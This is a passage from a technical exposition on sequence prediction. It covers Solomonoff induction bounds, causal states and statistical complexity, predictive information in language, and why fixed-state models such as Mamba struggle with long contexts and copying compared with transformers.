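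$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} \le K(\mu),$$

again up to a constant.

If a deterministic source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, Solomonoff's predictor can encode its whole infinite sequence in at most about 1,000 bits. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less, it adds at least one bit to the encoding, so it can do this at most about 1,000 times. It can give the correct bit a probability below 0.9 at most about 6,600 times, because each such prediction adds at least 0.152 bits. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of the source's complexity. The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. For example, a short program can write a million 0s and then switch to 1s, which causes a large error at the switch.

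If the 1,000-bit source is probabilistic, with an entropy rate of ⅔ bit per symbol, an ideal predictor needs about 667,000 bits on average for a million symbols. Solomonoff's predictor needs at most about 668,000, an average excess of no more than 0.001 bits per symbol. Over the first thousand symbols, however, the bound allows an excess of a full bit per symbol, which is too loose to be useful. The excess in wrong guesses, as opposed to bits, can keep growing, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of wrong guesses the ideal predictor makes, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

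This doesn't contradict Legg's theorem, because no program can compute $M$ exactly. That would require knowing which programs will eventually write $x$. A program can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more and more programs for longer, but there is no general way to tell how close the approximation is. Solomonoff's rule is therefore not a predictor in Legg's sense. The sequence that contradicts all its guesses still exists, but no program generates that sequence either.

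### Training code and trained weights

For computable predictors, program length trades off against errors on the data. A decoder that has the predictor's program and the arithmetic code of a sequence can regenerate the sequence. If the shortest program that generates a deterministic source's sequence is 1,000 bits long, the predictor's program and the code must therefore total at least about 1,000 bits. With a 200-bit predictor, the code must be at least about 800 bits long, while a predictor that contains the generator can predict the sequence with no code at all.

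A short learning algorithm can acquire complexity from its data. Its early predictions are poor, and the symbols it fails to predict give it information about the source. After enough data, the information it has stored can be much more complex than its program. Legg's $K(p)$ doesn't count this information, because the predictor receives the entire past as input at every step.

With neural networks, "the predictor" can mean the training code or the trained weights. The training code specifies the architecture, the starting parameters and the rule for updating them, and it can be very short. The compressor nncp is a predictor in this sense, since its archive contains no trained parameters. If the code takes $C$ bits to describe and the training data take $D$ bits, the trained weights take at most about $C + D$ bits, because running the code on the data with the same random seed reproduces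 them. This limit can be far above $C$. A simple program could therefore learn to predict language even if every network that already predicts it well is complex.

If a network with fixed weights predicts the deterministic 1,000-bit source perfectly from the first symbol, feeding its predictions back as input would generate the whole sequence. The network's description must therefore contain about 1,000 bits. A network that is allowed to make mistakes at first can get some of this information from the context instead.

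*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) reviews how this kind of learning arises. Suppose developers train a network on sequences from many sources, and each source $\mu$ supplies a share $w_\mu$ of the sequences. A Bayesian mixture achieves the lowest possible average loss. It starts with the weights $w_\mu$ and updates them as it reads each new sequence. A network that reaches this minimum still adapts to its context after its parameters stop changing. Its expected excess code length on $\mu$ is at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$ bits.

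If the 1,000-bit source supplied one in every 1,024 training sequences, the excess would be at most 10 bits. The network only has to recognise the source, because the weights already contain its description. Solomonoff's predictor, which has no training data, may need all 1,000 bits.

### Networks trained to imitate universal prediction

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of random programs, aiming to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They used a minimal programming language with seven instructions and ran each program for up to 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and at most 256 symbols of output. The time limit makes the data computable and also excludes the sequences that Legg's lower bound relies on, which take extremely long to compute. They trained several types of network, including transformers and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network), in three sizes.

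Nobody can compute the ideal loss on random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on it. They calculated this bound from the programs that generated the sequences, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound without seeing the programs, and larger networks generally did better. But the researchers say the bound is loose, so this doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal.

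In a separate test that gave clearer evidence, networks were trained on sources in which the probabilities of the next bit depend on a variable number of preceding bits. A known algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for these sources. The largest transformer matched that algorithm's performance, and the largest LSTM came close. This shows that a network can learn a Bayesian mixture over a large class of simple sources, though such a mixture is still far from one over all programs.

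Transformers trained on random programs gained only a little accuracy on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256, while LSTMs did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, scaled up the approach with a different data generator. He passed random characters through LSTMs with random weights, then fed some of the output into further random LSTMs to add more structure. Transformers trained on this data predicted six simple datasets better than chance without having trained on them, and larger models did better. On some data they also beat a model that predicts from counts of up to five preceding characters, but on other data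 this simple model predicted better. Two later projects develop the idea differently. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) also generates training data with programs in a minimal language, while *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) uses a narrower synthetic generator and tests the network on natural language it has never seen.

Good compression alone is weak evidence that a network approximates Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that any sufficiently general predictor should exploit statistical regularities, so a low loss doesn't show that a model weights explanations by program length. Other evidence suggests that large language models depart from Bayesian inference. Falck and colleagues found that leading models systematically violate a condition that Bayesian predictions must satisfy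 when the order of the data doesn't matter. Genewein and colleagues, who cite these tests, attribute such departures to the gap between real networks and the ideal minimum of the training loss.

Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that even a small gap in average loss can allow large errors on rare sources. Suppose a network's average loss per sequence is at most $\eta$ bits above that of the ideal mixture. Its excess squared prediction error, averaged over sources in their training proportions, is then at most $\eta \ln 2$. But on a single source of complexity $K$, the error can be on the order of $\eta\, 2^K$.

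For example, suppose a network predicts perfectly except after one opening string, which begins only about one in a million training sequences. After this string, it treats the next 10,000 bits as coin tosses. This adds at most about 0.01 bits to its average loss, so training does little to correct it. But on a source that always begins with that string, the network doesn't use the pattern for 10,000 bits. For a 1,000-bit source under Solomonoff's weights, the factor $2^{1000}$ makes the guarantee useless for any realistic gap.

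The guarantee improves if developers include more data from rare sources. For a family of sources that makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, Li and Teng bound the average excess error by a constant times $\log_2(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$. With a share $\lambda$ of 1% and a gap $\eta$ of 0.01 bits, the two terms are about 6.6 and 1, regardless of how complex the sources are.

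## How much of the past an optimal predictor must remember

Legg's predictors receive the entire past as input at every step, so his theorem sets no limit on memory. A predictor that sees each symbol only once, as the source produces it, must store whatever it will need later. The question of how much it must store has an exact answer if the source is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time, and the predictor already knows those probabilities. The predictor then has nothing to learn and only has to keep track of what the source is doing.

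### Causal states

Two pasts are equivalent for prediction if they give the same probabilities for every possible future of any length. The classes of equivalent pasts are the source's causal states. A fair coin has one causal state, since no past changes the odds. A sequence that alternates 0 and 1 has two, one for each possible last symbol, and so does a source that never produces two 0s in a row.

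The physicist Peter Grassberger proposed measuring a source's complexity by the minimum information needed to predict it optimally. As Shalizi recounts, Grassberger had no procedure for finding that minimum, and James Crutchfield and Karl Young supplied one by defining causal states. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) then proved that no optimal predictor can retain less information than the causal states do.

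Let $R$ be the state of a predictor's memory, which is some function of the past. The predictor is optimal if knowing $R$ leaves the future no more uncertain than knowing the whole past would. If one memory state lumps together pasts from two different causal states, its forecast is a weighted mixture of two different distributions. The mixture has more entropy than the weighted average of the two distributions' entropies, so the future is more uncertain given $R$ than given the whole past, and the predictor isn't optimal.

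Each memory state of an optimal predictor must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts with a total probability of zero. Anyone who knows $R$ can work out the causal state $S$. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so

$$H(R) \ge H(S) = C.$$

The entropy of the causal states, $C$, is the statistical complexity of the source. A predictor that stores only the causal state reaches this bound. Shalizi and Crutchfield show that any other predictor that reaches it has the same states under different labels.

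The definition compares entire futures, but a predictor must distinguish all the causal states even if it only forecasts the next symbol. This holds if it always gives the right probabilities for that symbol and updates its memory using only the old memory and the new symbol. For example, in the sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1, the next symbol is 0 both after a 1 and after the first 0, but a predictor with the same memory in both cases could not predict when the next 1 comes. In general, multiplying the next-symbol probabilities along any continuation gives the probability of that continuation, so the predictor's memory determines the probability of every continuation and must differ between causal states.

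In the source with no two 0s in a row, the last symbol is a 1 two thirds of the time, so

$$C = \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

A single predictor still needs a full one-bit memory cell to store two states. The figure of 0.918 bits is an average, below one because the source uses one state more often than the other. Storing the states of many independent copies together could bring the memory needed per copy close to this figure.

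### Why predictive information can be much smaller

The predictive information $E$ of a source is the mutual information between its past and its future. Bialek and colleagues express it through the entropies of blocks of symbols. If $H(L)$ is the entropy of $L$ consecutive symbols, the mutual information between a block of length $L$ and the next block, of length $L'$, is $H(L) + H(L') - H(L+L')$. $E$ is the limit of this quantity as both blocks grow.

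For the source with no two 0s in a row, the first symbol of a block has an entropy of 0.918 bits and each later one adds ⅔ of a bit. Subtracting ⅔ of a bit for every symbol in the block leaves $E = 0.918 - 0.667 \approx 0.252$ bits. This is also the total extra code length for a predictor that starts with none of the past, compared with one that has seen all of it, and here all of the extra length comes from the first symbol.

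The past affects the future only through the causal state, so $E$ equals the mutual information between the causal state and the future. A variable cannot share more information than it contains, so $E \le C$. The difference $C - E$ is $H(S|\text{future})$, the uncertainty about the causal state that remains after observing the entire future.

For the source with no two 0s in a row, this gap is ⅔ of a bit, as *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) reports. If the next symbol is a 0, the last one must have been a 1. If the next symbol is a 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the last one is equally likely to have been 0 or 1, and later symbols don't help determine which. That leaves one bit of uncertainty two thirds of the time, or ⅔ of a bit on average. The predictor still has to remember the last symbol, because it can't know in advance whether the next one will reveal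 what it was.

A related source, the even process, has the same entropy rate and statistical complexity but no gap. It produces 1s in runs of even length, separated by 0s. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, it is equally likely to emit a 0 or start another pair. The predictor has to remember whether it is in the middle of a pair. An observer can always infer this from the future output, because the number of 1s before the next 0 is odd in the middle of a pair and even otherwise. The predictive information therefore equals the statistical complexity, 0.918 bits.

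Shalizi and Crutchfield give a formula for sources in which each block of the last $R$ symbols corresponds to exactly one causal state:

$$C = E + R\,h,$$

where $h$ is the entropy rate. Consider a source in which each bit copies the bit ten places earlier with probability 0.55 and is its opposite otherwise. An optimal predictor has to store the last ten bits, which are equally likely to be any of the 1,024 possible strings, so $C$ is 10 bits. The entropy rate is 0.993 bits per symbol, which leaves a predictive information of only 0.07 bits. The ten stored bits are almost pure noise, but each of them slightly shifts the odds of a later symbol. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, make the same point about Markov sources, where the current state is all that matters: predictive information is at most the logarithm of the number of states, and randomness in the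 transitions reduces it.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also derive a bound modelled on Ashby's law of requisite variety. Remembering the past can reduce the uncertainty about the next symbol by at most $C$ bits. For the ten-bit source the reduction is only 0.007 bits, so an optimal predictor may need a large memory that improves its predictions very little.

### When generating is cheaper than predicting

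A predictor can need more memory than the machine that produces the data. One example is a source with two hidden states, A and B. In state A, the source always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. The machine spends half its time in each state, so it needs one bit of memory.

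An observer who sees a 0 knows that the machine is in A, but after the next 1 can't tell whether it stayed in A or moved to B. The observer therefore does not stay synchronised with this source after seeing a 0 (*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, 2011).

Suppose the observer has seen $n$ 1s since the last 0. The machine may have stayed in A throughout, or it may have moved to B after any one of the $n$ symbols and stayed there. Each of these $n+1$ histories has probability $2^{-n}$, and only one of them leaves the machine in A. The observer's probabilities are therefore

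$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad P(\text{B}) = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This pair of probabilities is the observer's belief state. Since only B can emit a 0, and does so half the time, the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is $\frac{n}{2(n+1)}$. This chance is 0 just after a 0, then rises to ¼, ⅓ and ⅜ as $n$ grows, approaching ½ without reaching it. Each value of $n$ gives a different forecast and is therefore a separate causal state, so an optimal predictor needs infinitely many states.

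A count of $n$ has probability $(n+1)/2^{n+2}$, so high counts are rare enough that the statistical complexity is finite. It is about 2.711 bits according to *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, nearly three times the generator's one bit.

The generator has access to the results of its own coin tosses, while the observer has to allow for every result that fits the data. In the predictor with causal states, the current state and the next symbol always determine the next state. The two-state machine lacks this property, and *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) notes that a machine for this source needs infinitely many states to have it.

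The optimal predictor has infinitely many possible memory states, but its program is very short. It stores one number $a$, the probability of A. After a 0 it sets $a$ to 1, and after a 1 it replaces $a$ with $a/(1+a)$.

Source by source, the quantities compare as follows.

| Source | Entropy rate, bits per symbol | Causal states | Statistical complexity, bits | Predictive information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
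| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating 0 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No two 0s in a row | 0.667 | 2 | 0.918 | 0.252 |
| Even process | 0.667 | 2 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Two hidden states, A and B | 0.678 | infinitely many | 2.711 | 0.147 |

(*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) prints 0.918 as the entropy rate of the third and fourth sources, but this is a slip, since 0.918 is their statistical complexity.)

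Predictive information is a lower bound on the memory of generators as well as predictors. Once a generator's hidden state is known, the past adds nothing about the future, so the past and future can share no more information than the hidden state contains. The last source in the table has 0.147 bits of predictive information, while its generator stores 1 bit and its predictor stores 2.711 bits.

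Other small generators are even harder to predict exactly. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) examines one known as mess3, whose belief states form an uncountable set. The entropy of its causal states is infinite, so no finite memory predicts it perfectly. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) studies sources of this kind by a dimension, which describes how quickly the required memory grows as the predictor distinguishes belief states more finely. (Researchers have since looked for belief states inside transformers.)

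### Settling for almost optimal prediction

For the source with hidden states A and B, a predictor needs infinitely many states only if it must be exactly optimal. A predictor without memory has an average loss of 0.811 bits per symbol, and an optimal one 0.678. Remembering only the last symbol reduces the loss to 0.689, which is 0.011 bits above the optimum. Remembering the last two symbols reduces this excess to 0.002 bits, and remembering the last three reduces it to 0.0006. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) finds that, under weak conditions, the predictive information lost on this source falls exponentially with the number of states.

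A predictor can also save memory by merging causal states with similar forecasts. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) describes a method that balances a penalty on memory against information about the future. When the penalty is large, the method merges states, and as the penalty falls towards zero, it recovers the causal states.

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that if a source has predictive information $I$, the best predictor that sees only the last $\ell$ symbols has an average excess loss of at most $I/\ell$ over an optimal predictor that sees the entire past. A window of $I/\varepsilon$ symbols is therefore enough to keep the average excess loss to at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem gives no finite bound if the predictive information is infinite, and for text it seems to keep growing with length.

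The result is surprising because exact prediction can require much more memory than $I$. Sharan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for some pairs of past and future, the shortest summary of the past that preserves everything relevant to the future is exponentially longer than the information the two share.

For a stationary source the proof is short. Let $e_\ell$ be the average excess loss of the best predictor with a window of $\ell$ symbols. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the past says about the future into one term for each future symbol:

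$$I = I(\text{past}; x_0) + I(\text{past}; x_1 \mid x_0) + I(\text{past}; x_2 \mid x_0, x_1) + \dots$$

The term for $x_\ell$ measures how much the older past would help someone who already knows the $\ell$ symbols just before $x_\ell$. That is exactly the excess loss of a predictor with a window of $\ell$ symbols, so

$$I = e_0 + e_1 + e_2 + \dots$$

A longer window never makes the best prediction worse, so each of $e_0, \dots, e_{\ell-1}$ is at least as large as $e_\ell$. Their sum is at most $I$, so $\ell\, e_\ell \le I$.

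For the source with hidden states A and B, the sum begins 0.133 + 0.011 + 0.002 and converges to 0.147, the predictive information in the table. Sharan and colleagues instead apply the chain rule to successive blocks of $\ell$ symbols, so their proof also covers sources whose probabilities change over time. Their intuition is that if the short-window predictor forecasts a symbol badly, but a predictor with the full past would have forecast it well, the symbol must carry information about that past. The short-window predictor can use this information once the symbol is in its window, and there are only $I$ bits of it in total.

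### An example with 1,024 hidden states

A hidden Markov source, like the one with states A and B, moves at random among hidden states and emits symbols that depend on them. If it has 1,024 hidden states, its predictive information is at most $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. With a window of 100 symbols, the average excess loss is therefore at most 0.1 bits per symbol, and with a window of 1,000 it is at most 0.01. These bounds hold no matter how long the starting state continues to affect the output, even if the effect is permanent.

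One such source repeats a fixed block of 1,024 random bits forever. Each symbol is correlated with symbols arbitrarily far back, but any 30 consecutive symbols almost certainly identify the position in the block, because the chance that a random block has the same 30-bit sequence starting at two different positions is about one in 2,000.

Storing the window can take more memory than prediction requires. A window of 100 binary symbols takes up to 100 bits to store, while the position in the repeating block takes 10. The theorem shows that a predictor can ignore everything older than the window with little increase in average error, but it doesn't give the smallest memory that would predict as well.

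Sharan and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible, using a source that emits a stretch of random bits and then repeats the first few. Suppose it emits 1,000 random bits, repeats the first ten, and starts again with new bits, and the predictor always knows its place in this cycle. The past and future share at most ten bits of information. A predictor that sees the last 1,000 symbols can copy each repeated bit from its original, so it has no excess loss. If it sees only the last 999, it just misses each original, and its excess loss is ten bits in every 1,010 symbols, or 0.0099 bits per symbol. The theorem's limit is 10/999, or 0.0100.

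This source also shows a weakness of average loss as a measure. A predictor with an excess of 0.0099 bits per symbol looks nearly perfect, yet it does no better than chance on the only ten predictable symbols in each cycle. Sharan and colleagues therefore read their theorem partly as a negative result. No single short passage contains a story's main message, and a model that ignored that message could still have a low average loss. They suggest scoring predictors only at selected points, which would be more like asking questions about a text than asking for every next word.

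### Why a short window can still be expensive

The simplest predictor with a window of $\ell$ symbols is a table. For every possible window, the table lists how often each symbol has followed it. With an alphabet of $d$ symbols, there are $d^\ell$ possible windows. For binary data and a window of 100 symbols, that is about $10^{30}$ rows, and with an alphabet of 1,000 symbols it is $10^{300}$. Filling in the table by counting takes at least as much data, unless most of the windows never occur. (The repeating block is such a case, since it contains at most 1,024 different windows.)

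Someone who knows the hidden Markov source doesn't need the table. A binary source with 1,024 hidden states has roughly a million transition and emission probabilities. A program can use these to calculate any entry in the table by starting from the long-run frequencies of the hidden states and updating its belief state for each of the 100 symbols in the window. This takes about 100 million multiplications per forecast. Updating continuously, without a window, takes about a million multiplications per symbol and gives the optimal forecast.

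The main obstacle is learning those probabilities from data. For a source with $n$ hidden states and an alphabet of $d$ symbols, an amount of data roughly proportional to the number of parameters, $n^2 + nd$, contains enough information to predict well. But Sharan and colleagues prove that, if a widely studied conjecture about random logical constraints is true, no efficient algorithm can always predict well from so little data. For some families of hidden Markov sources with large alphabets, any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $d$ would then need about as much data as the table does, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

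For binary data, Sharan and colleagues use a source with hidden parities in their argument. Suppose the source emits 1,000 random bits, followed by 100 check bits, in each cycle. Each check bit records whether its own secret subset of the random bits, which is the same in every cycle, contains an odd number of 1s, but the source flips the check bit 4% of the time. A learner could find the subsets by solving linear equations after about a thousand cycles if there were no flips, but with them, the fastest method they cite takes time and data that grow almost exponentially with the number of random bits.

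A learner that fails to find the subsets has to treat the check bits as coin tosses, which raises its average loss by about 0.07 bits per symbol. A predictor that has the subsets can store them in 100,000 bits of program, and needs only about 110 bits of working memory for the 100 running parities and its position in the cycle.

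## Why the memory needed for language grows with the length of the text

The predictors in the last section knew their source's probabilities in advance. A reader of an unfamiliar novel has to learn about the characters, the plot and the author's habits while reading, and any of these may matter later. For a source like this, the predictive information (the information that the past and future share) can keep growing with the length of the text, so a predictor that uses all of it needs a memory that grows too.

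### Three growth patterns

Bialek and colleagues classify sources by how fast this information grows. They split the entropy of a block of $T$ symbols into two parts,

$$H(T) = hT + E(T),$$

where $h$ is the entropy rate. The term $hT$ is the randomness that no predictor can remove. It cancels out of the mutual information between a block and everything that follows, which leaves $E(T)$ as the predictive information in $T$ symbols. $E(T)$ always grows more slowly than $T$, so the useful information per symbol shrinks towards zero.

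They illustrate the possibilities with three simulated binary sequences of a billion symbols each, modelled on chains of magnetic atoms. In the first, neighbouring symbols match with a fixed probability of about 88%. Only the last symbol helps predict the next, so $E(T)$ stays at about 0.47 bits for blocks of any length.

In the second sequence, the strength of the link between neighbours changes to a new random value every 400,000 symbols. Earlier symbols now help to estimate the current strength, and $E(T)$ grows as the logarithm of $T$. In the third, distant symbols also influence each other, with random strengths that are typically weaker at larger distances. Longer blocks reveal weaker influences, and $E(T)$ grows as a power of $T$. The total entropy $H(T)$ is close to a straight line in all three cases, so the difference is visible only after subtracting $hT$.

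A coin with an unknown bias shows where the logarithm comes from. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, so past tosses help to predict future ones only through what they reveal about the bias. After $T$ tosses, the observed share of heads typically differs from the true bias by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The tosses therefore pick out one of roughly $\sqrt{T}$ distinguishable values, which takes $\log_2\sqrt{T} = \tfrac12\log_2 T$ bits. A source with $K$ unknown parameters that the data can pin down in this way has

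$$E(T) \approx \frac{K}{2}\log_2 T$$

plus a constant. If all biases of the coin are equally likely beforehand, $E(T)$ is about 4.4 bits after a thousand tosses and 9.4 bits after a million. The memory required is larger, because an optimal predictor has to store the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits in the first case and 20 in the second.

Predictive information grows as a power law when no fixed list of parameters describes the source. Bialek and colleagues give the example of learning a smooth curve of unknown shape, where more data reveals finer details, so the number of things worth learning grows with the data. Eventually the predictive information exceeds that of any source with a fixed number of parameters. They saw only "hints" that language belongs to this class.

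### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1990, the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg re-examined Claude Shannon's experiments on how well people guess the next letter of a text. He proposed that the entropy of a text of length $L$ grows as $L^\beta$, with $\beta$ around 0.5. If this held at every length, the entropy rate of language would be zero, and a reader with enough context could predict almost every letter. His data covered at most 100 characters, far too few to establish that the rate is zero.

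Later work mostly uses a relaxed version that permits an ordinary entropy rate as well. If $H(L) = hL + AL^\beta$, the mutual information between the two halves of a text is

$$2H(L/2) - H(L) = A\,(2^{1-\beta} - 1)\,L^\beta.$$

The entropy rate has dropped out, so the relaxed conjecture concerns only what the two halves share.

The information theorist Łukasz Dębowski has argued that power-law growth in predictive information would rule out every finite-state model of language. A model with $n$ hidden states can hold at most $\log_2 n$ bits of predictive information, and power-law growth exceeds that limit once texts are long enough. He attributes the growth to texts describing things consistently. What a text establishes early on remains true later, and longer texts establish more.

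In a toy source that behaves this way, coin tosses settle the answers to an endless numbered list of yes-or-no questions before the text begins. Each statement in the text then gives the answer to one question, chosen at random with probability proportional to $1/k^2$ for question $k$. The two halves of the text share one bit for each question that comes up in both. This shared information grows as the square root of the length, from about 80 bits on average for halves of 10,000 statements to about 810 bits for halves of a million. No finite set of states could keep track of all the answers.

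A model can store facts that hold across many texts, such as the capital of France, in its parameters. The running memory it needs grows because of information particular to the text being processed.

### Measuring the exponent

The exponent $\beta$ is hard to measure because the mutual information depends on the probabilities of long passages, which nobody can estimate by counting. In 2015, Dębowski used compression programs to compare the size of two blocks compressed jointly with their total size when compressed separately. He obtained an exponent of about 0.95 for texts of up to millions of tokens. This is probably too high, because a general-purpose compressor has no built-in model of English. It learns common spellings and phrases from the first block and saves bits on the second, even if the two texts have nothing specific in common. The same procedure would find shared information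 between two series of independent tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, where the true value is zero, because the compressor has to learn the bias.

*Tensor Networks and Efficient Descriptions of Classical Data* (2021) reports an exponent of about 0.82. However, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) argue in *L2M* that its estimates break a basic rule of information theory. A passage of 50 symbols appears to share more information with the next 50 symbols than with the next 150, even though the 150 include those 50. The texts were also no longer than 200 symbols.

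Chen and colleagues instead used large language models to supply the probabilities. Their direct estimate is how many fewer bits a model needs to encode the second part of a text when it has the first part as context. A second estimate compares how well the true continuation and a continuation from another text fit the first part. They applied both estimates to Wikipedia and to a collection of books published before 1919, mainly with Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

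Both estimates followed a power law over thousands of tokens when they divided the texts into equal halves. Further tests with unequal splits gave exponents between about 0.6 and 0.83, depending on the collection, the split and the estimator. An error in the model's probabilities can distort such an estimate in either direction, since

$$\text{estimate} = \text{true value} + \text{error without context} - \text{error with context},$$

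where each error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's.

With short texts, the error without context tends to dominate. The model treats the second part as the start of a document, although it may begin mid-sentence, and so gives it too low a probability. Chen and colleagues partly corrected for this using counts of word fragments and of pairs of fragments. With long texts, the error with context probably dominates, because the model doesn't use all the information in the first part. The estimates are then too high for short texts and too low for long ones, which flattens the curve. Chen and colleagues therefore think the true exponent is higher than the one they measured.

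Their comparison of models supports this. On the same long texts, DeepSeek V3 Base and a smaller LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters gave lower estimates of the shared information than the largest LLaMA did. The measured exponent thus partly depends on how well the model uses long contexts. A power law over thousands of tokens also can't show that the growth continues forever, since a finite-state source with enough states would look the same over that range. But that source would need at least $2^{680}$ hidden states to match one of the fitted curves, which gives about 680 bits at 1,000 tokens.

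Earlier research measured the mutual information between pairs of single tokens instead. This mutual information falls as a power of the distance between the tokens, which some researchers took as a sign of long-range structure like that of physical systems at a phase transition. Chen and colleagues show that this measure can be a poor guide to how much a predictor must remember. If a source picks one token at random and repeats it forever, the mutual information between two tokens is the same at every distance, yet a predictor only needs to remember the last token. They also construct two families of sources with the same decay between pairs, but the information shared between blocks grows as a power of the length of the text in one family and only as its logarithm in the other.

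### What a limited context costs

The exponent determines how quickly a longer context improves predictions. The first $\ell$ of the excess losses $e_0, e_1, e_2, \dots$ of predictors with ever longer windows add up to $E(\ell)$. If $E(\ell)$ grows as $\ell^\beta$, the individual terms must fall as

$$e_\ell \propto \ell^{\beta-1}.$$

When the predictive information is finite, doubling the window halves the short-memory theorem's limit on the excess loss. Under a power law with $\beta = 0.5$, halving the excess loss takes a window four times as long, and with $\beta = 0.8$, one 32 times as long. The average gain from each extra token of context is small, but it declines so slowly that very long contexts remain worthwhile.

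*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* uses a power law of this kind. It tracks the loss of a transformer trained on short stories at many context lengths $n$. The loss curves for different $n$ coincide once they are rescaled by a quantity that falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.

### The L2M condition

Chen and colleagues derive a condition on architectures from the growth of shared information, which they call the long-context language modelling (L2M) condition. They define a model's history state as the smallest set of stored values that, together with the current token, determines all its later predictions. The history state is the hidden state in a recurrent network and the keys and values in a transformer. Keys and values are vectors that each attention layer computes for every token and reuses at later tokens.

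The first half of a text can affect a model's predictions for the second half only through the history state and the current token. By the same reasoning that makes statistical complexity an upper bound on predictive information, the two halves can't share more information under the model's probabilities than these contain:

$$I_{\text{model}} \le C \cdot \dim(z) + \log M.$$

Here $\dim(z)$ is the number of values in the history state, $C$ is a constant that reflects how much each value can hold, and $M$ is the size of the vocabulary. If the information shared in real text grows as $L^\beta$, a series of models that captures all of it at every length needs a history state that grows at least as fast.

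A transformer meets this condition automatically because its stored keys and values grow in proportion to the length of the text, which is faster than necessary. With $\beta = 0.8$, going from 1,000 to a million tokens multiplies the shared information by about 250 but the stored keys and values by 1,000. The total computation also grows as the square of the length, because the transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

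Recurrent networks have a history state of fixed size. So do state-space models such as Mamba, which are related to recurrent networks and train efficiently on long sequences. Computation per token stays constant in both, but a model of a given size must fail the condition once the text is long enough, and a larger model just fails at a greater length.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers and two versions of Mamba on artificial data in which the shared information grows as a power of the length. They could calculate the data's exact probabilities, so they measured each model's error directly. The transformers' error per token stayed about the same as the sequences grew to 4,096 tokens. Small Mamba models did worse on long sequences, and only much larger ones came close to the transformers.

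The results on old books were similar. A transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted the early tokens about equally well, but the transformer predicted the later ones better. A transformer with 355 million parameters started out behind a Mamba model with 790 million but caught up by the end of the 4,096 tokens. Tan and colleagues' comparison of RWKV with an attention-based model fits the same pattern.

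But the bound probably doesn't explain these gaps. The fitted curve that gives 680 bits at 1,000 tokens gives about 2,100 bits at 4,096, and a state of a thousand 32-bit numbers can hold 32,000 bits, so the small Mamba models had more than enough room in principle. They may have failed to learn which information to keep, or to store it in a form they could use later. The L2M condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a transformer can satisfy it and still use its context badly. Chen and colleagues add that a large Mamba model can be more efficient to run than a smaller transformer, so their results don't make Mamba the worse design.

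### Copying from a fixed-size state

A fixed-size state fails most clearly at copying. Suppose a network reads a string and then has to reproduce it. Once the string has ended, the network's output depends only on its state. A state of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible values, so the network can copy at most a fraction $2^{b-L}$ of all strings of $L$ bits. The same counting argument rules out short programs for most strings.

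*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit for every model with a fixed-size state, however many parameters it has and however long it computes. A state of a thousand 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Ordinary text is more predictable, so the same state could in principle hold a longer passage.

They also show that a transformer with only two layers can copy long random strings. At each step, it takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same tokens in the original, and writes the token that followed them. The number of parameters it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. The memory for its stored keys and values still grows in proportion to the length, but the counting argument shows that no method could do much better on random strings.

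Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers learned the task from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. The researchers also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. That transformer made more errors when a sequence of five or more letters occurred twice in a string, which suggests that it had learned to look up short sequences, as in the two-layer construction.

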